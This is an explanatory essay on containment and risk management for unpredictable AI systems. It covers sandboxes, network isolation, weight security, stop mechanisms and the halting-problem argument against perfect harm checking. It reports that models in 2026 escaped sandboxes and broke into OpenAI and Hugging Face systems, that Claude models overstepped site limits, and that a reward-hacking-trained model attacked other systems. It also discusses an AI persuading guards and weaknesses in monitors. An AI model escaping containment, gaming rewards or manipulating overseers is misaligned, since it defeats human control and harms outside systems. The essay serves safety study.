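# Containment and risk management as strategies for AI systems that behave unpredictably

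## What do containment and risk management mean, and in what sense is AI unpredictable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, run it and act on other computers with little supervision, and the people who build them cannot fully predict what they will do. There are two broad ways to use such systems safely. Containment means limiting in advance what a system can reach or affect. The limits are meant to hold whatever the system does. Adaptive risk management means repeatedly identifying, estimating and reducing risks, and changing the safeguards as evidence comes in. Most organisations use some of both, so it is easy to overlook how different they are.

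A coding agent illustrates the difference between containment and risk management. It is a language model (a neural network that developers train on text) with tools that let it read files, write code and run commands. Suppose a company wants one to maintain its payment system. It can run the agent on a machine that holds a copy of the code and has no outside connections, and have engineers transfer the finished changes to the payment system. Or it can run the agent on its live network, where the agent can query the real database and repair faults as they occur.

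### A bound and an estimate

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is close to the offline arrangement by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes default settings in which the agent has no network access and, on a user's own machine, the operating system typically confines its changes to the current project folder. Programmers call such a constrained environment a sandbox. In a risk assessment of Codex, OpenAI identified the accidents that the sandbox removes. On a user's own computer, the agent could mistakenly delete files or misconfigure the device. With network access, it could also destroy data in a remote database or flood a server with requests. An agent with no connection to the database can't wipe it, so there is no need to estimate how likely that is.

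The main attraction of containment is that it limits what a system *can* do. The limit depends on permissions, cables and the operating system, and it applies to clumsy and hostile agents alike, as long as its enforcement has no gaps. But it restricts only the agent's direct access to things outside the sandbox. A sandboxed agent can still write insecure code, which an engineer could then copy into a live payment system.

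On the live network, the company has to rely on an estimate of what the agent *will* do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) illustrates what estimating both involves. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) checks the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

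To measure severity, Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from 0 (a reversible change in a local folder) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a production database counted as 7. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained an unrequested harmful action at level 7 or above, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the safeguard's classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

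Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. In the experiment with paid testers, it came from the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, and Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". A company can accept residual risk that falls within its risk tolerance, the highest combination of probability and severity it will allow. Tail risk, the risk of very unlikely but extremely harmful outcomes, is the difficult part. An agent might misname a file every day, and might destroy the customer records and every backup once in many thousands of deployments. The company would learn a lot about misnamed files from a few weeks of logs, but almost nothing about destroyed backups.

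Products often combine containment and risk management. OpenAI wants Codex to work freely on low-risk tasks inside a bounded environment and to stop for review before riskier ones. A company can send those reviews to a second AI agent, which lets low-risk and medium-risk actions proceed where policy allows and refuses critical ones. Containment therefore applies until the agent asks to leave the sandbox, and the decision then depends on an estimate of risk. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes settings that range from a complete block, through a list of permitted sites, to unrestricted access, and the looser settings rely more on such estimates.

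It isn't always obvious whether a safeguard provides containment or risk management. Claude Code has "hard deny" rules for actions its classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. The rules are absolute, but the classifier that enforces them can make errors. A machine with no network connection blocks the same leak even if nothing detects the attempt.

### Three kinds of unpredictability

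If developers could predict their systems well, risks would be easy to estimate and containment would be mostly unnecessary. "Unpredictable" can mean three things. An engineer may not know which command an AI agent will run next. A developer may not know, before training a new model, whether it will be able to find security holes in a payment system. And neither may know how often the agent deletes live data, which could be once in a thousand jobs or once in ten million.

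Trained neural networks show all three because nobody writes their behaviour as rules. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, the model's parameters, until the model scores well on a mathematical objective such as predicting the next word. As Bengio and colleagues explain, that objective captures only part of what developers want, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. They therefore cannot predict a model's next action from its parameters, or predict from the objective which skills it will pick up as its score improves. Users will also put the model in far more situations than any test can include, so testing can miss rare failures. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but AI developers cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind.

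Researchers disagree about how unpredictable new abilities are. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sets out the usual view that large language models (LLMs) improve predictably as developers make them larger, but that nobody can tell in advance when a particular ability will appear. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers some experimental support. It examines Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size trained from different random starting values. Prediction error fell smoothly during training, but certain abilities arrived abruptly and at random, when a model learned the attention pattern (roughly, which parts of the input to connect) that a task required. Earlier work that the paper builds on found that models of the same size may either solve a task reliably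 or fail at it entirely, depending on their random starting values.

These models are tiny by current standards, and there is also evidence on the other side. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) surveys claims of this kind and finds that nobody has conclusively verified their assumptions, such as the assumption that simpler models lack the ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews research finding that accuracy on tasks often follows a simple curve as training computation grows, at least under controlled conditions. But it also reports that models with similar training computation differ widely once developers have refined them after the initial training. Bengio and colleagues find that this later refinement accounts for a growing part of recent progress. The curves may therefore cover less and less of what a developer needs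 to forecast.

Unexpected abilities make both containment and risk management harder. A company's risk estimates describe the model it tested, and its containment measures may have been designed for a less capable one. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a partial remedy. If researchers can find the levels of training error at which dangerous skills tend to appear, developers could prepare tests and safeguards before a model reaches them. This would make some new abilities predictable, but it is still only a research hope.

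A model can behave well throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of real requests. Researchers have made measurable progress in forecasting such rare behaviours. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test query would produce a specified bad behaviour. The highest probabilities they found rose in a regular way as they tried more queries, so they could extend the trend to volumes up to a thousand times larger than the test. This helps with risk management, but someone must first specify the behaviour, so the method doesn't cover unknown risks, which are ways of causing harm that nobody has yet identified or assessed.

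### Predicting an agent smarter than its overseers

Some theorists make the much stronger claim that no amount of research will make single actions fully predictable. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if we know those objectives. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions by doing whatever they predicted the system would do, so they would be as smart as the superintelligence. By definition no person is, so no such person can exist. Yampolskiy also points to Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding whether a program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem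 is related to the proof that containment is undecidable.

The argument is sound enough, but it only rules out predicting *every* decision exactly. Yampolskiy grants that people can still do better than chance and can make some predictions about systems they design. The proof also considers only predictions made by an unaided person. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), a work on free will, Aaronson observes that one agent can predict another with only slightly more computing power than the other has. A developer with a copy of the coding agent could in principle run the copy first and watch what it does. This is of limited help because the agent's inputs on a live network depend on other people and machines, and because the developer could see a command in advance without knowing what it will lead to.

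People can predict what an AI system will try to achieve without being able to predict how. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, knew that it would try to win. They could not foresee its moves, or they could have played as well themselves. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. As a player gets stronger, observers become less sure of its moves and more sure of the result.

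In Arbital's thought experiment, an observer assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves every turn. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those same probabilities. The observer has identical expectations about each player's next move, but should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a strong move for reasons the observer missed, whereas one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

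This matters for anyone who manages risk by reviewing an agent's actions individually. A reviewer might judge the likelihood of each command correctly and still have no idea where the whole sequence leads without knowing what the agent is aiming at. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict the arrival without being able to predict any single turn, because the friend knows the way and wants the passenger to catch the flight. Deep Blue's programmers chose its criterion for a good move, but the developers of a coding agent have only a training objective that partly matches their intentions. If the agent has picked up a somewhat different aim, greater skill makes the unwanted result more likely. The chess case therefore supports confident estimates only where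 someone has good evidence about the goal, and for trained networks that evidence is weak.

People who design containment have to decide where to put the barriers, even though a barrier can work without a forecast of the AI's moves or goals. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. The term concerns human understanding, so it can apply even to an agent in a secure sandbox. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces. In the strong form of uncontainability, the agent relies on facts that people lack, and they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. Yudkowsky's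 example is someone from the 11th century looking at a sketch of an air conditioner.

Whether this defeats containment depends on how many options the agent's surroundings offer. Nobody can outplay a competent human at noughts and crosses, however intelligent they are, because the game has too few options. Running the coding agent on an offline machine rather than a live network brings it somewhat closer to that situation. But Yudkowsky notes that every computer is part of a very complicated physical world, so a designer's list of exits may be incomplete. Yampolskiy quotes a similar historical argument, that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th. One reply is that people understand some domains, such as chemistry, well enough to rule out certain feats there for an agent of any intelligence. For today's agents, a small, well-understood set of connections looks like a considerable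 advantage over an open one, but designers of a system far smarter than themselves can only estimate whether their list of exits is complete.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) classes such walls, shut-off mechanisms and tripwires as "capability control". He contrasts this with "motivational control", or designing a system that has no motive to cause harm. He says researchers generally agree that capability control is at best a temporary measure for a superintelligence. That judgement concerns future systems, so it does not settle how well walls work for a coding agent in 2026.

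### One system or a whole technology

Everything so far concerns containing one system. The company's sandbox, if it holds, limits only the copy of the model inside it. Containing a technology instead means limiting who can obtain, copy, modify and run systems of a given kind anywhere. Yampolskiy's collected definitions include a "global" version of the control problem, which covers all advanced AI systems on the reasoning that a single uncontrolled one could be enough to pose a threat.

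An organization can fully contain its own AI system while the underlying technology remains uncontained. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the original safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that people can then replicate and modify such models outside any controlled environment, which makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace. A bank might run an open-weight coding agent in a flawless sandbox while a criminal group runs the same agent on the open internet. The bank's sandbox would not restrict the criminals' agent, and measuring its own agent's errors would do little to help the bank estimate what the criminals will do with theirs. Containing the technology would require action by whoever controls the weights and by governments in more than one country, because developers in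 one jurisdiction often supply systems that are used and cause harm in another.

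## What does it take to contain an AI system, and what does it cost?

Containing an AI system takes several barriers, because no single barrier blocks every route to harm. A system with no internet connection can still damage the machines around it, and a thief can still copy it. A developer therefore has to isolate the system from outside networks, restrict its inputs and outputs, limit its permissions, protect its weights and have a tested way to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened most of these measures in 2026, after models being tested reached outside systems they were supposed to leave alone.

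### Isolation from outside networks

The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, in which no cable or wireless link connects the system's machines to any outside network. The system then has no direct way to attack outsiders or exchange data with them. A looser arrangement lets the machines connect to one another and lets the company's staff access them over a network, but uses software to block traffic to the internet. This is easier to work with, but it fails if somebody gets the settings wrong.

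OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes sandboxed environments the main protection while a model is still in research. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), describes three nested barriers. The innermost is a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions. A virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one, separates the job from the hardware beneath it. Network and cloud boundaries around the whole cluster block internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the barriers are nested so that a single compromised job or service is not enough to open a way out. Anthropic reached a similar view after its own incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration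 of the test environment.

The biggest change of the year came on 23 October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its frontier models, its most capable ones, now train on stored copies and simulations of the web instead of the live internet. A language model first learns from a fixed store of text, which needs no connection. The stronger containment applies to a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Some of those tasks involve searching the web or using online tools. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026), a republished TechCrunch article, quotes the company's description of "indexed and cached web content" that models can use without interacting with anyone else's systems.

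In a stored copy of the web, a page doesn't respond when a model submits a form or cancels an order, unless somebody has simulated the real site's response. The copy also lacks current prices and news. Nobody yet knows whether models trained on a stored copy will perform as well as models trained on the open web.

About two weeks earlier, on 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases where its Claude models overstepped their limits on real websites, with minimal effects. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI's policy is broader because it also applies to training.

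Anthropic had already made a hardened sandbox with no internet access the default in August for outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models. Testers check the sandbox before every evaluation. They should also have the model itself look for weaknesses in it beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic allows exceptions because some evaluations need the internet, but it and the tester first have to work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope.

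Until that autumn, employees of the leading companies had insisted that cutting training off from the internet was close to infeasible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in October that research teams would practically have to move into the data centres. He doubted that the safety benefit justified such a large burden on a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers build and modify the training environments, which draw on tools from many fields. OpenAI's announcement later that month showed that isolation was more feasible than employees had claimed, but they had not exaggerated the burden. When the company first tightened its research systems in the summer, it stopped every frontier-model job on its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined the jobs one by one. It paused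 reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, its most capable upcoming model, were still waiting.

### Narrow channels and small permissions

Every contained system needs at least one channel to the outside so that people can see the model's output. Anthropic's rules for outside testers allow only one, to the model's application programming interface (API), through which a program sends text to the model and receives the reply. The agent needs this link because the sandbox holds its files and tools, while the model runs on other servers. The keys that authorise use of the API stay outside the sandbox so that code running inside it can't copy them.

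Narrow channels limit both what the system can send out and what outsiders can send in. Limiting what comes in matters because an attacker can hide instructions to an agent in a web page or an email. Narrow channels also slow work down. The engineers in the payment-system example could carry ten finished changes a day across to the live network, but a company with hundreds of agents would need many more engineers, or a second model to check the first one's output. With a second model, the company would again be relying on an estimate of how often the checker makes mistakes. At the extreme, a system that could only answer yes or no could tell an engineer whether a patch looked safe, but it couldn't write one.

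Agents can also communicate with each other. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Isolating each agent would keep one agent's error or bad idea from spreading, but it would also stop them from dividing up a proof.

Permissions determine what a system can do to the things it can reach. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving each account only the rights its current task requires. An agent with a read-only account can inspect the payment database but can't delete a row. The most dangerous rights are standing privileges, which an account holds permanently, whether or not it needs them. OpenAI has reduced these in its research environment and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold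 model weights or customer data, and now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate.

Narrow permissions mostly block unplanned work. A read-only agent might find a corrupted record overnight and have to leave it until someone grants permission to repair it. That person has to understand the request, and after dozens of requests it is tempting to grant the permission permanently.

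### Protecting the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's restrictions, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can, and the developer can't undo this by improving its sandbox later.

The usual scale for measuring this kind of security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels. A developer's level depends on the strongest kind of attacker its defences would probably stop.

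| Security level | Attacker it would probably stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisation, in a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
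| SL5 | The most capable such organisations, in a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Because the scale rates defences by the attackers they can stop, a developer's level can fall even if its defences stay the same. If AI agents let one professional do the work of ten, defences that used to stop a small gang might stop only a lone attacker. The lower levels mostly involve good ordinary security. At higher levels, Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access them and hardening the software through which anyone uses the model. SL5 calls for a completely isolated network, and they thought companies would need help from national-security agencies to achieve it. Such isolation would make it hard to serve customers over the internet and would slow research, because researchers routinely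 load weights onto different machines for experiments.

The size of a large model makes its weights somewhat harder to steal. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each fill a terabyte. If the network lets out at most one megabyte per second, copying them takes a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, which gives monitors time to notice. One megabyte is several hundred pages of plain text, so the limit would hardly affect a small research group. A public service with millions of users would need far more capacity, and a slow leak could go unnoticed in its ordinary traffic. The limit also wouldn't protect a password, which takes up only a few dozen bytes.

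Anthropic says it has to guard against its own models hacking their way out, as well as against attackers who use AI models to break in. Starting in April 2026, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training and paused most new product features. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work by early summer, so the disruption lasted months, but it came while the company was competing hard to release products.

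### A way to stop the system

A stop mechanism limits how long a failure can last. *Control Room* describes OpenAI's, a central system of the same name that connects every research job in which a model produces output. Once someone decides to stop a job, its output ends within 35 seconds. The system acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the job forgot to include a way to stop it. The delay exists because those servers briefly store the results of permission checks, so a job can continue until its stored approval expires. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

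If Control Room breaks down, frontier research jobs stop too, a design engineers call fail-safe. An attacker who disabled Control Room would therefore halt the research rather than let it continue without oversight, but an ordinary fault would also interrupt harmless jobs.

The 35 seconds begin only when someone has decided to act. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, the monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If it looked like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff then had 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the job if they couldn't, so an hour might pass before anyone pressed the button. In one case in September, monitoring flagged a training job within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI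 now has such jobs halt automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For anything that needs human judgement, faster decisions would probably save more time than cutting the last 35 seconds.

Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, with large differences between jobs. Halting a system can't recall an email it has already sent or stop a copy on somebody else's computer.

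Stopping a research job usually wastes only computing time. If an AI agent runs a live payment system, stopping it might stop the payments, so the company would need staff or older software that could take over at once, and would have to rehearse the changeover. Without that preparation, managers would have a strong reason to hesitate when an alert came in.

### Release to vetted users

A developer can also release a model only to people it has vetted. OpenAI does this with its strongest abilities in cyber defence, through Daybreak, and in the life sciences, through Rosalind. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards that block cyberattack work. Ordinary customers get models that have those safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.

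Limiting access to vetted users only partly contains the model. It makes anonymous misuse harder and gives defenders a chance to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. It also keeps the weights with the developer, who can withdraw access. But it does less to limit what the model can reach. A vetted hospital could give the model wide permissions on a live network. A criminal could also steal a vetted user's password. Anthropic has been preparing separate security practices for the partners who use Mythos 5.

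Restricted release also excludes people with good reasons to use the model. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software has security holes to fix, but may be less likely than a bank to pass vetting. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and confining advanced cyber abilities to a small number of organisations. It argues that criminals can do real harm even with mid-tier models when so much software is old and badly patched. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion because it earns money from wide release, but the technical point is sound, since finding a security hole takes the same skill whether the aim is to patch it or exploit it.

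### Should containment come first?

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later led Microsoft's AI division, has made the best-known case for accepting these costs. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, uses "containment" very broadly to mean a society's ability to monitor, restrict and if necessary shut down a technology, including through laws and treaties as well as sandboxes. The book argues from history that useful technologies become cheaper and spread, and are then very hard to take back, so the means of restricting them have to exist beforehand. Suleyman has since argued that containment should also come before alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, because it is no use trying to steer a system that you have no power to control.

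Containment is appealing partly because it is easier to check than a model's goals. An engineer can test whether a connection is closed, but nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm what it is aiming at. OpenAI says that alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm from models in research. These models may not have finished their safety training, and they carry out huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

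Writers on AI safety forums also argue that containment is useful even when it is imperfect, while alignment may not help until it is nearly complete. An imperfect barrier still delays the system until it finds the gap, and each failed attempt warns the builders and lets them make repairs. But if training gives a very capable model nine-tenths of the aims its developers wanted, the model might pursue its remaining, unwanted aims just as effectively, and its good behaviour in everything else would give nobody a reason to look for them.

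The contrast is too sharp. Some containment failures, such as a single theft of the model's weights, can't be undone, and there is evidence that imperfect alignment helps with current models. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete its task. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less, though the public models are not perfectly aligned. The experiment doesn't show how a far more capable system that hid its aims would behave, which is the case the forum argument is mostly about. For current agents, though, even alignment that is far from complete seems to make containment easier.

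The harder objection to containment is what developers give up by isolating a model, and OpenAI's procedure shows when this becomes decisive. Before a public release, employees start using the model in their daily work, and it gets access to the internet and to the company's internal chat, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and from then on relies more heavily on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. If it kept the model isolated, it would not learn how the model behaves in real work, which is one of the purposes of this stage.

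Customers want the same connections, because an AI travel agent has to reach the airline's website and a support agent has to see the customer's account. Isolation is much less limiting when a finished result can pass through a narrow channel and someone can check it, as with mathematical proofs or software that engineers can test against a copy of the real system. For such work, there seems little reason to run a powerful new model any other way. But much of what businesses pay agents to do is act on live systems, and an isolated agent can only prepare that work for someone else to carry out. A company that insisted on isolation for everything would lose those customers to competitors that didn't, which is why Adler objected to doing it unilaterally.

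## Can containment be made to hold?

A company that accepts the drawbacks of isolation still needs to know whether its barriers will work. Some computer scientists think nobody could ever guarantee this for a very advanced AI system, and they have a mathematical proof to support them. Security researchers reply that physics and mathematics also limit what such a system could do. The failures of 2026 mostly came from how companies built and ran their barriers, which neither theory covers in much detail.

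### The undecidability proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use "containment" in an unusual sense. They imagine a superintelligence that is connected to the outside world and supervised by a control program. The control program stops the superintelligence if there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. This requires a checker that takes a program R and an input D, which represents the state of the world, and determines whether running R on D will harm anyone. The checker must always finish and always be right.

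The proof shows that no such checker can exist. It relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can decide this for every program and every input. A perfect harm checker would make it possible, as the following steps show:

1. Suppose that the checker exists.
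2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, called HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something certain to harm people.
3. T is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world, so it can't harm anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore causes harm if T stops and causes none if T runs forever.
4. Show HaltHarm to the checker without running it. If the checker answers "harmful", T must stop. If it answers "harmless", T must run forever.
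5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T and I, and it could do the same for any other program and input. Turing and Church proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

For example, T might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop if it finds one. The checker could then settle the conjecture by determining whether HaltHarm is dangerous. It could settle every other conjecture of this type in the same way, which is far more than anyone should expect from a safety check.

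To extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program and that the world could present it with any program. Predicting what it will do is then at least as hard as predicting what every program will do. But a system doesn't have to be very intelligent to satisfy these assumptions. A coding agent that runs whatever code it finds online comes close, and so does an ordinary laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee of safety, and that their phones have not started a nuclear war. They doubt that a superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, but grant that computability theory can't settle the matter.

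### What the proof leaves open

The theorem rules out a perfect forecast of harm, but containment in the ordinary sense of limiting what a system can reach doesn't depend on one. Step 3 of the proof assumes that this kind of containment works, since HaltHarm is only a useful test if T can't affect anything outside itself. If anything, the result is a bigger problem for a company that connects its agent to a live network and relies on predicting which actions will be harmful.

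The result also concerns all programs at once, so it doesn't prevent an engineer from seeing that a particular program, such as one that prints the date and stops, is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many marks as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, the record holder among programs with five internal states was one from 1989 that runs for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show whether about 40 others stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the 1989 program was the winner. Mathematicians solved the five-state problem case by case, although no single procedure can solve it for programs of every size.

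A general-purpose agent is harder to check, because what it does depends on its input. If that input can include any program, predicting what the agent will do means predicting what any program will do. An engineer could fully understand the agent's own code and still not know what it would do after downloading someone else's. Restricting the inputs therefore matters as much as choosing which program to run.

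Real computers also have limited memory, whereas the proof assumes no limit. A computer with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state, and it will then repeat itself forever. In principle, someone could therefore decide whether any program on it halts by waiting that many steps. In practice this is hopeless, because a machine with just 1,024 bytes of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

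A time limit is more useful. If a company ends every job after an hour, a checker can run a copy of the job in a sandbox for an hour and see what happens. HaltHarm then poses no paradox, since T either stops within the hour or it doesn't. But the copy has to receive the same inputs as the original, and nobody can copy all the people and computers that an agent on a live network will encounter. Prediction is therefore very hard in practice, though not logically impossible.

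A designer can avoid the theorem by dropping the requirement that the container let every harmless action through. Suppose the container allows a job only if it finds a proof, within ten minutes, that the job will stay within its limits, and blocks everything else. It never has to decide the hard cases, and if its proofs are sound and its designers have chosen the right limits, its only mistakes are to block some harmless jobs. An air gap is a cruder version of the same idea, because it blocks all traffic without examining it.

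Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply and think it would make a superintelligence useless. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has the properties its designers want, works for restricted classes of programs, and engineers have used it in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling. But people would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and the paper argues that such problems are too open-ended for these techniques. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness that the theorem doesn't support. It is also less convincing when people can check the system's output separately, as they can with a mathematical proof. And engineers could formally verify the container instead of the AI, since they can keep the container simple.

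### Limits on the attacker

Researchers at RAND have looked for limits on what an AI system can do, whereas Alfonseca and colleagues look for limits on what overseers can know. Geist and Moon argue that mathematics and physics would constrain even a superintelligence. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) propose building defences on such constraints from computational complexity (how much calculation a problem requires), information theory and the difficulty of manipulating physical objects. They call the resulting building blocks "primitives", a term from security engineering. Engineers combine primitives into protocols, then add working practices that keep the protocols usable.

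In their main example, Alice sends a message to Bob while an AI adversary called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan's abilities grow, Alice and Bob add defences. They take their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is the one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length that they use only once.

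The one-time pad shows how a mathematical limit can defeat any amount of intelligence. Suppose AIvan intercepts an encrypted four-letter message. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible messages, and for each of them exactly one key would have produced the letters AIvan sees. One key gives SELL and another gives HOLD. All the keys were equally likely, so the intercepted letters give AIvan no reason to prefer any message over another. Everyday ciphers are weaker because they rely on calculations that experts believe would take too long, and a much smarter attacker might find a shortcut.

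AIvan could try to steal the key or persuade Bob to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as "side channels", or ways for an attacker to get around a technical defence. They argue that persuasion doesn't always work and that each attempt risks exposing the attacker, so Alice and Bob could require several people to approve any release of the key. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of three guards, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of persuading all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But a single lie, such as a fake emergency order from their manager, might convince all three, and the chance would then be close to one in ten. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several safeguards at once.

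Vermeer and Heitzenrater present their proposal as a hypothesis and concede that "perfect containment may never exist". They hope instead to make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to detect, so that defenders have time to respond.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, objects that humans have already beaten several of the proposed safeguards. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site, crossed an air gap. Cryptography and radio shielding fail if someone manipulates the people in charge of them. The commentary adds that the RAND approach requires repeated security reviews, which could take years, while AI systems might improve much faster.

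These objections show that a working barrier requires much more than a sound primitive, but they don't refute the claim about physical limits. Stuxnet reached the equipment without breaking any physical law, because the site still exchanged files and devices with the outside world. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) adds that a physical limit on computing power need not stop a system from becoming much more intelligent, even if it is already comparable to Einstein. A superintelligence could be subject to every limit on RAND's list and still be far more capable than its guards. The RAND work makes it plausible that some barriers could resist any attacker, but whether a particular organisation can build one and keep it intact depends on the organisation.

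### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped the sandbox meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but it depended on outside software with flaws that nobody had discovered, so no risk estimate made before the test could have included them.

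OpenAI was slow to detect the whole problem, even though warning signs appeared early. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during training. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access in late May. But when the models' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not grasp the wider problem. Staff repaired the affected service, and the hacking tests resumed. The models were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. The OpenAI security alert that exposed the whole affair came on 19 July, 54 days after the first access.

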